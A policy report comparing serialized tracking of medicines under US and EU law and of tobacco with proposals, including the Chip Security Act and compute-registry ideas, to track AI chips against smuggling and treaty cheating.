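# Serialized tracking of drugs and tobacco as a precedent for tracking AI chips

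## Tracking individual items, and the proposals to do it for AI chips

Serialization means giving each unit of a product its own identifier, where older practice gave one number to a whole batch or model. A company or government can then record who made a particular unit, who bought it, and whether it has already been used. The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 (DSCSA) and the EU Falsified Medicines Directive of 2011 (FMD) require this for medicines. The Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products (the Protocol), a treaty adopted in 2012 under the World Health Organization, requires it for cigarettes. Since 2023, researchers and members of the US Congress have proposed related schemes for AI chips, the specialised processors, many of them from the American company Nvidia, that data centres use to train and run AI models. As of 5 December 2026, no US statute requires such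 a scheme, though Congress may be days away from voting on one.

### One carton, from factory to buyer

On the packing line, a printer puts a small square barcode on each carton of heart tablets. The barcode holds a product code, which every carton of that medicine and strength shares, and a serial number that no other carton of the product has. Together they form the carton's unique identifier. The manufacturer uploads the identifier to a repository, a database that stores identifiers and the events people report about them.

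The carton then goes into a case with 47 others. To avoid having to open the case at every loading dock, the packer gives it its own code and records the 48 identifiers inside. This linking, called aggregation, lets one scan of the case replace 48 scans, provided the record still matches the contents. When the manufacturer sells the case to a wholesaler, it also sends a transaction record listing the identifiers, the seller, the buyer and the date. The wholesaler splits the case, sells three cartons to a pharmacy and writes a similar record for that sale. Anyone who can connect the records can find who holds the carton now (tracking) and who held it before (tracing), hence "track and trace".

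At the counter, the pharmacist scans the carton. If the identifier is in the repository and has not been used, the pharmacist hands over the tablets and the system marks the identifier as used. In the EU drug system, this last step is called decommissioning.

Suppose a criminal photographs this carton and prints its code on a thousand counterfeit cartons. The first carton with that code that a pharmacist scans will pass. The second will fail and raise an alarm because the code has already been used. The alarm shows that two cartons carried the same code, but not which one was fake. If a counterfeit was scanned first, the genuine carton triggers the alarm. Every genuine carton in a batch will also fail if the manufacturer forgot to upload that batch's codes, so someone has to investigate to find out what caused an alarm.

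End-point verification is a cheaper design. The manufacturer registers the carton when it enters the supply chain and the pharmacist checks it when it leaves, and nobody has to report every holder in between. The copied code still fails the pharmacist's check, but there is no complete record of who held the carton.

### Genuine, in whose hands, and where

People who talk about "tracking" tend to conflate three separate tasks: proving that a unit is genuine, knowing who holds it, and knowing where it is. A car's chassis number, for example, helps to show that it is the car the factory built, and the licensing office's register gives the owner's name. If the car is stolen, the owner can't locate it with either of these and would need something like a transmitter in the car.

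End-point verification of medicines does only the first job. Transaction records do the second, as long as each holder reports honestly. Neither does the third directly, because the goods' location can only be inferred from the address of the firm named in the record, and smugglers exploit the assumption that the goods are there.

The distinction matters because a serial number might help against two different crimes. One is getting a bad product into a legal supply chain. A falsified medicine, meaning one with a false identity, source or history (whether or not it infringes a trademark), starts outside that chain and has to get past a pharmacist. The check works because the pharmacist who scans the medicine wants to keep falsified products out.

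The other crime is diversion, which means moving a genuine product to a buyer or market for which it was not authorised. The product's identifier is genuine too. The person best placed to report the diversion is the seller responsible for it, and the buyer has no scanner and doesn't want one. Scanning products at the counter doesn't help if the diverted goods never get there. Serialization can still help, but only after someone has seized the goods. When customs officers seize a lorry of cigarettes, for example, the codes can point them to the last distributor on record.

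Chip smuggling is the diversion of genuine products. The buyers want real Nvidia processors and get them, and they would notice fairly quickly if a fake could not do the calculations. Drug tracking systems rely mainly on the pharmacist's check for a false or already used code, which addresses counterfeiting, a problem that chip exporters mostly do not have. Governments want to know who holds the chip and, above all, which country it is in.

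### Why governments want to follow AI chips

In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce banned the sale of high-performance chips to China, partly out of concern that they might help to develop weapons against the United States or to commit human rights abuses (Shavit 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*). The rules on which chips China can buy have changed since then. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal 2026), the US government now allows sales of Nvidia's H200 processor to China case by case, and Congress is preparing to ban sales of the next generation, Blackwell, for at least 18 months.

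A ban on direct sales to China leaves an indirect route, in which a company in a permitted country buys servers and some or all of them go on to China. People long argued about the extent of this smuggling, but its existence is no longer in dispute. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee under questioning that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Huang maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with export controls. Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. Nvidia is investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates smuggled chips, after Megaspeed blocked some efforts to inspect shipments, and has found no proof so far, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling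 in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Tracking is supposed to help in cases like this, where the seller knows who bought the goods and suspects they were moved on, but cannot tell whether they were.

A second motive for tracking chips is older than the current legislation. Some researchers expect governments to agree one day on limits to AI training, and they want to know where the chips are because such an agreement would need a way to detect cheating.

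### The registry proposals

Shavit's paper is the clearest case of the second motive. In it, a "Verifier", such as a government or an international body, wants to confirm that a "Prover", such as a company or another government, has not trained a forbidden model. The chips' firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in memory. The Prover would keep a transcript of each training run, and inspectors would examine a random sample of the Prover's chips and match snapshots to transcripts.

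Random inspections can detect a forbidden run only if the chips used for it are on the list from which inspectors draw their sample. Suppose the Prover declares N chips and uses k of them for a forbidden run. Inspectors who examine n declared chips at random will miss all k with a probability of about (1 − k/N)^n. If 500 of 10,000 declared chips were used and the inspectors examine 60, that probability is 0.95^60, or just under 5%, even though they examine only 0.6% of the declared chips. If the Prover instead buys 500 chips that are on no list and uses those for the run, sampling the list cannot detect it, whatever the sample size.

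The third part of Shavit's design is a directory of chip owners, which the countries that produce the chips would maintain by monitoring the supply chain. It would record an owner for every chip, so that nobody could amass a secret stock and then understate their total. The directory would have to be more complete than a drug repository, where missing records for a few cartons cause some false alarms at the counter, because a few thousand missing chips could be the secret stock it is meant to prevent. Shavit acknowledges that no directory started now can be complete, since sellers had already shipped hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023. Many of these lack the necessary security features, and governments may not be able to locate them. Shavit expects them to matter less as newer chips outpace them.

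*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists an "international AI chip registry" among the ways governments could gain visibility into AI development. The registry would record who owns each advanced AI chip, and the parties would update it at every transfer. A registry of chips is more plausible than one of algorithms because chips are physical objects that governments can count, large clusters of them are hard to hide, and a few firms dominate the key steps of production. This concentration is probably the most useful property for a registry, since the first entry for each chip can come from one of a handful of companies. It doesn't help with resale, where the registry has to follow chips through many owners.

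Sastry and colleagues offer the registry as an illustration but do not recommend it. They disagree considerably among themselves about which of their mechanisms would be desirable at all, and they warn that governing computing power can expose sensitive commercial information and give people a reason to evade the controls.

These proposals mostly invoke the nuclear precedent. Shavit compares the problem to uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and points to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 and the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Shavit also mentions the missile inspections under the US–Russian START treaties and, for domestic oversight, the records of financial transactions that regulators require firms to keep. Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to what they call the compute–uranium analogy. These authors do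 not rely on the comparison with medicines and tobacco, so it should not be taken as the field's standard example.

The comparison with pack tracking is still worth making because there are years of experience with its record-keeping, although it is a weak guide to the politics of inspection. The nuclear analogy helps explain why rivals might let inspectors in, but it is less useful for record-keeping. Enriched uranium is a bulk material that inspectors weigh and sample, whereas a chip registry has to follow separate objects through sales, repairs and resales.

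By 2025 and 2026 the emphasis had shifted from treaties to export enforcement, and from a directory of owners to something closer to a chain of custody, an unbroken account of who controls a chip from delivery to disposal. The Chip Security Act proposes one version, and Nvidia has its own. On 30 November 2026, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States (younger cloud firms that mainly rent out AI processors) to run its free monitoring software. The software uses server data and communication delays to infer whether chips are at their authorised site, and it already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). However, it covers customers who have agreed to install it, and they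 are not the most likely smugglers.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 15 May 2025 with seven co-sponsors from both parties (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). It has changed a good deal since. The most recent full text is an amendment to the House's annual defence bill that Huizenga offered in June 2026 (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The description below follows that text unless noted.

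The bill's central provision gives the Secretary of Commerce a year from enactment to require every covered chip that goes to a foreign country, or changes hands within one, to have a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other that the Secretary adds. Covered chips are export-controlled chips designed or marketed for data centres. Chips inside the United States are exempt.

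The phrase "chip security mechanism" sounds like a piece of hardware, but the definition is much wider. It accepts any of the following:

- periodic audits or inventories on site, at the destination that the government approved for the buyer;
- periodic attestations by a company with its headquarters in the United States, by its subsidiary, or by another firm that the Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
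- location checks by "ping", in which a trusted server exchanges signals with the chip;
- other mechanisms, or combinations, that can show "with significant confidence" that no illegal diversion has happened.

An attestation requires the company to certify, in a way the government can verify, that it keeps continuous and secure control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal. This is a chain-of-custody requirement in statutory form. It suits a large American cloud company that runs its own data centres abroad, but a reseller could hardly meet it.

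The ping is the only method on the list that measures location from a distance. A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most 150 × t kilometres away. If a server in Singapore gets the reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres. It cannot be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

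A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is where it should be, because a distant chip can't look near unless somebody copies its key and answers from a computer in, say, Singapore. But a slow reply, or none, is only weak evidence that the chip has been moved to somewhere like Shenzhen, because the network may be congested or somebody may have unplugged the chip.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. That version requires the Commerce Department's final rule to include a duty to inform the department's export-control bureau whenever the mechanisms "fail to confirm" that a chip has not been illegally diverted, or when there is evidence of tampering. Those who must report get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism first. A drug repository raises an alarm when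 a code turns up where it should not. The bill relies on missing confirmations instead, because they are almost the only sign that a diverted chip can be counted on to give. It is unclear how many chips that have not been diverted would also go unconfirmed, and the bill leaves the threshold for reporting to the rule-writers.

By June, reporting was no longer mandatory. Under the House Rules Committee text, the final rule "may include" a reporting requirement. Rehman's comparison of the original bill and the committee version shows that the deadlines had been pushed back earlier, between those two versions.

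| Provision | Original bill, May 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 | Defence bill amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a mechanism | within 180 days | within one year | within one year |
| Rule on reporting diversion | within 180 days | within one year; the rule must include the duty | within one year; the rule may include the duty |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | within one year | within two years | within two years |
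| Requiring the stronger mechanisms | "shall" | "may", up to two years after the assessment | "may", up to two years after the assessment |

Taking the last two rows together, stronger mechanisms might not arrive until about four years after enactment. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal training, also objects that the audits are merely "periodic". An operator who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare the premises. That seems right, and it suggests a further worry about diversion, which is that a dishonest operator could borrow chips for the day to replace missing ones. An auditor would notice this by checking each chip's identifier against a list, but not by counting racks.

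The June text, however, never mentions serial numbers, and its closest provision to a registry is a set of optional powers. The Secretary "may" verify the ownership and location of exported chips, keep a record of each one with its location and current end-user, and require anyone who designs, makes, sells, distributes or exports the chips to supply the information for that record. If a future Secretary used all of these powers, the result would be much like the registry that Sastry and colleagues listed, but under one government instead of many. The Act also allows the Secretary to use none of them, which would leave a system of local checks without a central list.

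Several limits protect the industry. The text does not direct the Secretary to require kill switches, geofencing (which would disable a chip outside a set area), or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. It places no duty on factories that only make chips designed by other firms. The Secretary can waive the requirements if they would unduly burden American competitiveness and foreign chips not covered by the rules have become plentiful enough, but must send Congress a quantitative justification at least 30 days beforehand.

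### Where the bill stands

The Chip Security Act had not become law as of 5 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 26 March, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* reports that the vote was 42 to 0. The bill would cost the government little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates spending of $12 million from 2026 to 2031, if Congress appropriates the money.

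Its supporters then sought to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's version would include the Chip Security Act, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which contains the Blackwell ban, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. In November the three were still under consideration. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the industry's trade association had called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible", while Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, said that Nvidia's own staff had privately told him they could do it.

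Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December. According to Faisal, the negotiators needed only Scott's approval, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills. Faisal also relays a Bloomberg report that the full package could appear within days. Both chambers still have to pass it and the president has to sign it. Until the negotiators publish their text, it is also unclear whether it will say that a missing chip "must" be reported, as it did in March, or "may" be.

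## Legal texts: how US and EU drug laws link a package to a record

The Chip Security Act leaves future rule-writers to decide who must keep records and when somebody has to report a missing item. Congress has already settled both matters for medicines in the DSCSA, and the European Union has done so in the FMD and a later regulation that fills in the details. American and European cartons carry almost the same barcode, but the two laws tie it to different records. In the United States, the seller gives the buyer a record of every sale, and each firm keeps its own copy. In Europe, the manufacturer registers the carton in a shared database and the pharmacist marks it as used, but most sales in between leave no entry there.

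### An American carton and its papers

Suppose the carton of heart tablets has the serial number 7K2M9Q. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* defines the carton's product identifier as having four elements: the National Drug Code, which identifies the product; a serial number of up to 20 letters and digits; the lot number, which covers a whole production batch; and the expiry date. The manufacturer has to print all four in a square barcode and in readable characters.

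The law applies to the "package", the smallest unit that the manufacturer intends to sell to a pharmacy. The tablets inside have no identifier of their own, so if a pharmacist counts thirty out of a large bottle, nobody can look up the tablets the patient takes home. The law covers most finished prescription drugs for people, with exceptions such as blood for transfusion, medical gases and some intravenous fluids.

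Two records have to reach the buyer no later than the sale itself. The first is the transaction information. It gives the product's name, strength, dosage form and drug code, the size and number of containers, the lot number, the dates, and the names and addresses of the seller and the buyer. Since 27 November 2023 it must also contain the product identifier of every package in the sale, so a wholesaler who buys ten cases of 48 cartons should receive 480 serial numbers. (Small pharmacies have an exemption from some of the newer duties, which runs until November 2027 according to the FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*. The FDA is the Food and Drug Administration, the American medicines regulator.)

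The second record, the transaction statement, is a set of seven declarations about the seller's conduct. The seller declares that it is authorised, that it bought the product from an authorised firm, that it received the previous owner's records, and that it has systems for verifying products. It also declares that it did not knowingly ship a suspect or illegitimate product, give false information, or alter the product's history. A careless wholesaler who passes on a fake in good faith has therefore not made a false declaration.

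A wholesaler or pharmacy may not accept ownership of a product without these records. The Act requires a full set when a product changes owners, even if it never leaves its shelf. But a firm that moves a product from its own warehouse to its own pharmacy has not, in theory, made a transaction, as Shope points out in *Towards Global Harmonization*. A pharmacy chain can therefore truck a carton across the country without creating a record under the Act.

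Firms must also trade only with "authorised" partners. For a manufacturer this means a valid registration with the FDA, and for a wholesaler or pharmacy it usually means a state licence. This rule probably stops more crude counterfeiters than the barcode does. Anyone with a printer can copy a barcode, but to sell fake drugs to a careful pharmacy, a counterfeiter also needs a licence or a licensed firm that will take the goods. The rule is much weaker against a dishonest wholesaler that holds a licence, because it passes the check.

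### Receiving, storing and taking back

When a case arrives, the buyer has to decide whether the 48 serial numbers in the electronic record match the 48 cartons inside. The FDA's *Enhanced Drug Distribution Security at the Package Level* (2024), which is nonbinding guidance, accepts that buyers will often infer the contents from the code on the case, but recommends doing so only if the manufacturer's or repackager's seal is intact. If someone other than the buyer has broken the seal, the buyer should treat the contents as suspect, unless a government inspector opened the case and left paperwork to show it.

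Some mismatches are ordinary mistakes. The record may list ten bottles when only nine arrived, or the seller may have left out an address. The guidance gives the two firms ten business days to sort out the error, and the buyer should not resell the goods until they do. But it treats two packages with the same serial number as a suspect product from the start, because a packing mistake is unlikely to explain the duplicate.

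Manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies have to keep their transaction records for at least six years. If they investigate a suspect product, they must keep the records of the investigation for six years after it ends.

US law has special rules for returned drugs. When a pharmacy sends back surplus cartons for the wholesaler to resell, a fake can slip in because the wholesaler has no particular reason to distrust the pharmacy. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who accepts a return for resale must be able to match it to the records of the original sale. A wholesaler must also verify the product identifier before reselling the goods, either on each sealed case of a single product and lot or, if the case is open, on every carton. Under the Act, verifying means checking whether the identifier matches one the manufacturer assigned. The manufacturer has 24 hours to answer a verification request, though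 many firms use a shared electronic service, which the Act permits.

No similar check takes place when the patient collects the medicine. The Act excludes dispensing from its definition of a transaction, and it requires pharmacists to verify serial numbers only when they have a suspect or illegitimate product. The counter scan described earlier is a European requirement. An American pharmacist may hand over package 7K2M9Q without scanning it to verify the serial number, and nobody then marks the number as used.

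### Suspect and illegitimate products

Under the Act, a product is "suspect" if there is reason to believe it may be counterfeit, diverted, stolen, dangerously adulterated, part of a fraudulent transaction, or otherwise unfit and likely to cause serious harm. It becomes "illegitimate" when credible evidence shows any of these.

A firm with a suspect product must first quarantine it, which can mean a locked cage or just a clearly marked area. It then investigates with its trading partners, goes through the transaction records and checks the identifiers. Pharmacies have a lighter duty than wholesalers and must verify the identifiers on only three packages or 10% of the suspect stock, whichever is more. If one package out of 20 has an invented serial number, a pharmacist who checks the minimum of three at random has a 15% chance of picking it. The number check alone would therefore probably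 miss the fake, though the pharmacist must also investigate in other ways.

If the suspicion proves groundless, the firm may sell the product. If the product is illegitimate, the firm has to take it out of the supply chain, keep a sample for laboratory analysis, and within 24 hours notify the FDA and any direct trading partners who may have received it. Those partners then search their own stock and quarantine what they find. A warning therefore spreads from one firm to its suppliers and customers, and reaches the whole country only if the FDA or the firms pass it on.

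### Tracing by asking each owner in turn

No federal database holds these records. The FDA guidance describes three arrangements: one shared database, many separate databases, or a few large ones. It recommends either of the last two, because the firms wanted to keep control of their own data. The government therefore starts a trace by sending a request to a firm.

An inspector who finds a suspicious package with serial number 7K2M9Q in an Ohio pharmacy could trace it back one sale at a time. The pharmacy would name wholesaler B as its supplier, wholesaler B would name wholesaler A, and wholesaler A would name the manufacturer, which would confirm the first sale. Under the U.S. Code, a pharmacy normally has two business days to answer, and the other firms have 24 hours each. If every firm took all the time allowed and the inspector asked them one at a time, the trace would take about five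 days, or longer over a weekend. To save time, the inspector could question the pharmacy and the manufacturer at once, since the manufacturer's files also identify the first buyer.

The seller and the buyer both keep a record of each sale, so a package can still be traced if one firm's records are missing. If wholesaler B has gone bankrupt and wiped its computers, the pharmacy's records still show a purchase from B, and wholesaler A's records still show a sale to B. But if two firms in a row are missing, nobody else has a record of the sale between them. For the same reason, a crooked wholesaler and a crooked pharmacy can leave a sale between them unrecorded or record a false one.

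Officials may use this procedure to request transaction records only during a recall or to investigate a suspect or illegitimate product. The Act does not let them continuously track who owns which drugs, and it does not require firms to report their holdings.

Buyers once received more of this information with the goods. From 2015, sellers had to provide a "transaction history", which was supposed to list each earlier sale back to the manufacturer. A pharmacist might notice from it that the tablets had passed through an unfamiliar broker in another state. But the history identified drugs only by lot, without serial numbers. Congress also let wholesalers who bought directly from the manufacturer omit the lot number and the original sale and shipment dates, and the history for later sales had to go back only to that wholesaler.

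This requirement ended on 27 November 2023, the same day that package-level records became a legal requirement, according to the FDA's *DSCSA Exemptions from Certain Requirements Under Section 582 of the FD&C Act* (2024). Firms must instead have systems that let them help assemble the chain when an official, or a trading partner investigating a suspect product, asks for it. The buyer now gets the identity of each carton but can see only one step back. This seems better for investigating a problem but worse for spotting one. A buyer who sees the full history may become suspicious when no one otherwise would. But the last dishonest owner can forge a whole history that travels with the goods, and it is much harder to forge records held by four separate companies.

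The Act took ten years to reach this stage and longer to enforce. The *DSCSA Factsheet December 2026* (2026), from the wholesalers' trade association, the Healthcare Distribution Alliance, describes the Act's final requirements as now in effect.

### A European carton enters the database

A European carton carries the same four elements, plus a national reimbursement number where a country requires one. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/161* (2022) sets out the rules. They cover most prescription medicines, with exceptions ranging from contrast media to the fly larvae that doctors use to clean wounds. The only non-prescription medicine they cover across the EU is omeprazole, a treatment for excess stomach acid, in two strengths.

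The US definition requires a unique serial number, while the EU one also requires the number to be hard to guess. Manufacturers must generate it with a randomising algorithm, and the chance of guessing a valid number must be below one in 10,000. If the numbers ran in sequence, a criminal could buy one carton and work out the codes of the next thousand. With random numbers, a criminal who invents 1,000 codes has less than a 10% chance of getting even one valid code. Copying real codes therefore works better than inventing them, and the rest of the system has to deal with copies.

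Before releasing the carton for sale, the company licensed to market the medicine must make sure the carton's identifier is in the repositories. These form a two-tier system called the European Medicines Verification System (EMVS). National repositories store the serial numbers for the countries where the company plans to sell the carton. A central hub stores the product and batch data without the serial numbers, and passes messages between countries.

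Suppose the manufacturer meant carton 7K2M9Q for Germany and a trader legally resells it in Poland. The Polish pharmacist's scan goes to the Polish repository, which has no record of the number and forwards the query to the hub. The hub uses the product data to identify Germany as the intended market, and the German repository sends back the carton's status. This normally has to happen while the customer stands at the counter. The regulation requires each repository to respond to at least 95% of queries within 300 milliseconds, not counting internet delays.

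The system covers 31 national organisations, more than 124,000 pharmacies, about 4,200 wholesalers and 10 billion packs a year, according to *European Medicines Verification Organisation* (Mjaanes, 2025), a presentation by the head of the non-profit body that runs the hub. Ten billion packs a year is an average of about 300 a second.

### Wholesalers check some cartons, pharmacists all of them

European wholesalers do not have to verify drugs they buy from the manufacturer, from the company that holds the marketing licence, or from a distributor whom that company has named by written contract. They must verify drugs that come from any other wholesaler and drugs that customers return. The idea is that fakes are more likely to enter through secondary trading than through a delivery from the factory. Wholesalers can look up the named distributors in the system to see whether a delivery needs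 checking.

A check leaves the identifier active, so another firm can check it again later. Only decommissioning changes its status. Pharmacists must decommission each carton when they supply it to the patient. Hospitals can do it at any time while they have the medicine, because nurses would otherwise have to scan boxes on the ward. A pharmacist who supplies only part of a carton decommissions it when first opening it. If the internet is down, the pharmacist writes down the identifier, hands over the medicine and completes the scan later.

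Because pharmacists make mistakes and customers change their minds, a pharmacy can reverse a decommissioning within ten days, at the same premises, provided the carton has not reached a patient, expired, or been recalled or reported stolen. After ten days, the carton can't return to saleable stock, even if it is in good condition and never left the pharmacy.

Under the European Commission's regulation, a scanned code counts as authentic if the repositories contain an active identifier with the same product code and serial number. If they don't, an alert appears on the pharmacist's screen and in the system, and the system flags a potential falsification unless the product is marked as recalled, withdrawn or due for destruction. If the result suggests the carton may be fake, the pharmacist must not supply it and must inform the authorities immediately. The organisation that runs the repository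 must investigate every flagged incident and, if it confirms a falsification, tell the national authorities, the European Medicines Agency and the Commission.

Because the barcode is on the box, a criminal could buy an empty genuine box, put something else inside, and the code would still pass. The EU therefore also requires an anti-tampering device, such as a seal or glued flap, that shows whether anyone has opened the carton. The pharmacist must inspect this device as well as scan the code. The inspection uses no database, so it depends on the quality of the seal and how well the pharmacist examines it. The European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024) acknowledges that the lack of precise design rules can make the device less effective. There is an international standard for such seals, but manufacturers do not have to follow it.

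### A database without locations

The system covers 10 billion packs a year, but it can't be used to find them. The same Commission report explains in a footnote that the information in the system gives no overview of stocks, and that "it does not provide the location of the medicinal packs". The Commission adds that the system was not designed for that purpose. Manufacturers had told the Commission's consultants that they wanted to turn it into a track and trace system, and some national authorities liked the idea because they hoped it would help them deal with medicine shortages.

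The gap comes from the wholesalers' exemption. Suppose that carton 7K2M9Q goes from the factory to a distributor named by contract, and from there to a pharmacy in Leipzig. The manufacturer uploads its serial number in March and the pharmacist decommissions it in September. For the six months in between, the repository may list it only as "active". The entry would look the same whether the carton was on a shelf in Hamburg, stolen or lost at sea.

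The repository keeps an audit trail of who did what with a carton, but only at the places where somebody chose or was required to scan it. The European Commission's regulation also restricts access to this trail. Each firm owns the data its scans create, and the organisation running the repository may not look at them without written consent unless it is investigating a potential falsification. National authorities have access to supervise the system, investigate falsifications, handle reimbursement and monitor the safety and use of medicines. The regulation does not list looking for diverted goods as a separate purpose.

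### A fake carton with a copied code

Take the earlier counterfeiter again, this time with the code of 7K2M9Q on 1,000 boxes of chalk tablets.

In Europe, suppose the counterfeiter sells the boxes to a wholesaler through an intermediary. The wholesaler has to verify them because the seller is not a named distributor. If the genuine carton is still active, all 1,000 boxes pass, because each scan checks only whether 7K2M9Q exists and is unused. An attentive employee or decent warehouse software would notice the repeated serial number, but the regulation does not require the repository to raise an alert about it.

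The first pack numbered 7K2M9Q to be scanned at a pharmacy counter passes, whether it is real or fake, and every later one raises an alert. The pharmacist and the national organisation that runs the repository both learn of the problem within about a second. At most one of the 1,000 fakes can get past pharmacists who scan properly and act on the result.

A more patient counterfeiter would copy 1,000 different codes from 1,000 genuine cartons and put one on each fake. When two cartons share a code, the first to reach a pharmacy counter passes and the second sets off an alert. If the fake and the genuine carton are equally likely to arrive first, about 500 fakes will pass, and patients will have taken them home before the genuine cartons set off alerts. Investigators would at least have 1,000 alerts and a strong hint that somebody had access to a particular consignment.

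In the United States, the counterfeiter faces different obstacles. A pharmacy can buy only from an authorised firm, and the sale must come with transaction information listing the serial numbers and a signed-off set of declarations. These requirements should stop an unlicensed seller. But a licensed wholesaler taking part in the fraud can supply a record with a real drug code, lot number and serial numbers. If the pharmacist has doubts and asks the manufacturer about 7K2M9Q, the manufacturer must say within 24 hours whether the number matches one it put on a package. It will answer yes, because the number is real, but it need not know whether another pharmacist dispensed that carton last month.

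The copy can still be discovered in several ways. Someone may receive two packages with the same serial number, which the FDA considers suspect. A pharmacy may return the fake to a wholesaler that cannot match it to a sale because it never sold the pharmacy a package with that number. Or an investigator may trace two cartons numbered 7K2M9Q and find that they had different first buyers, although the manufacturer sold only one carton with that number. All of these depend on chance in how the packages move or on someone who is already suspicious. Whoever compares the two records learns of the copy first, and the FDA hears about it up to 24 hours after that firm concludes that the product is illegitimate.

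The EU system is therefore better at detecting copied codes. US records take longer to reveal a fake, but they are more useful to investigators tracing who sold it.

### A genuine carton that goes abroad

The second case is diversion, as in chip smuggling, and involves no counterfeiter. A licensed wholesaler buys the genuine package 7K2M9Q and quietly sells it to a broker on another continent, where the manufacturer never authorised its sale.

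American officials would probably not notice. The wholesaler's files would show a purchase and no sale, as they do for any carton still in stock. No other firm is expecting 7K2M9Q, and the Act sets no deadline for accounting for it. The files would reveal even less if a pharmacy sent the carton abroad. The last entry would be the pharmacy's purchase, just as if a patient had taken the tablets, because dispensing does not create a transaction record either. To discover that the carton was missing, an inspector would have to count the stock and compare it with purchases, sales and prescriptions.

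The Act lists diverted products among both suspect and illegitimate products, but the FDA's *Definitions of Suspect Product and Illegitimate Product for Verification Obligations* (2023) applies the term only to goods entering the American supply chain. A product is diverted if it left that supply chain and someone brings it back, or if it is labeled for a foreign market and someone sells it in the American one. A carton that leaves and stays abroad fits neither description, so its departure alone does not trigger the duties to quarantine, investigate and notify. This makes sense because the law exists to protect American patients, who are in no danger from tablets in another country.

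In the EU, a wholesaler must scan and decommission a carton before exporting it, which lets the repository mark it as exported. If a dishonest wholesaler ships the carton without scanning it, the identifier stays active, nobody gets an alert, and the entry remains in the repository until at least a year after the expiry date or five years after release, whichever is later.

The system can detect a carton's return only if the exporter obeyed the rules when the carton left. If the two cartons come back, the lawfully exported one fails at the first European pharmacy that scans it, but the smuggled one passes because it is still active.

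The regulation contains one alert that depends on where a pack is scanned. After the United Kingdom left the EU, the Commission added a "non-Union pack" warning for medicines made and labelled for the British market, or for Britain together with Ireland, Cyprus or Malta. It appears if somebody scans such a pack outside Northern Ireland, Ireland, Cyprus or Malta. The alert means that a genuine pack with a genuine code is in the wrong market. This is close to what an export-control agency wants, but it works only because a pharmacist in France, for example, has a duty to scan the pack.

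If customs officers abroad seize the carton and pass on the serial number, the American system lets the manufacturer look up its first buyer, that buyer look up the next, and so on until a wholesaler has no onward sale to show. Investigators then know whom to question, provided that each firm recorded its serial numbers correctly and that the authorities treat the carton as suspect, so that the duty to answer applies. In the European system, the repository can show which company marketed the carton and for which country, and perhaps a scan or two along the way. If the wholesaler bought from the manufacturer and never scanned the carton, its name may not appear at all. Investigators then depend on the manufacturer having recorded which serial numbers went to which customer, which the regulation does not require.

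The EU requires manufacturers to pay for the shared repositories that hold the records, but pharmacies and wholesalers must buy their own scanners. The American Act sets up no shared system, so each firm pays for its own.

| | United States (DSCSA) | European Union (FMD) |
|---|---|---|
| Record holder | Each owner, for its own purchases and sales | National repositories run by industry non-profits, with a hub that routes queries |
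| Points of checking | Purchase, against the seller's record; returns to a wholesaler; any suspicion | Returns; purchases from wholesalers not named by contract; export; supply to the patient |
| What the records contain | Each change of ownership as far as the pharmacy | Upload, any scans along the way, and decommissioning |
| Who pays | Each firm, for its own systems | Manufacturers for the repositories; users for their scanners |

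## Legal texts: how the tobacco protocol and the EU tobacco system track packs

Drug laws do little about genuine products that go abroad, but smuggling genuine products is the main crime in tobacco. Thirty years ago, according to Joossens and Roman (2025) in *Do almost 200 billion unique identifiers on tobacco products facilitate investigations*, most smuggled cigarettes moved by the container. Companies legally exported cigarettes, without paying duty, to countries that had no market for them, and the cargo then disappeared into the contraband trade. Smokers got genuine cigarettes at a discount, and governments lost the tax. Gilmore, Gallagher and Rowell (2018), in *Tobacco industry's elaborate attempts to control a global track and trace system*, cite an estimate that a third of the world's exported cigarettes ended up on the illicit market in the 1990s.

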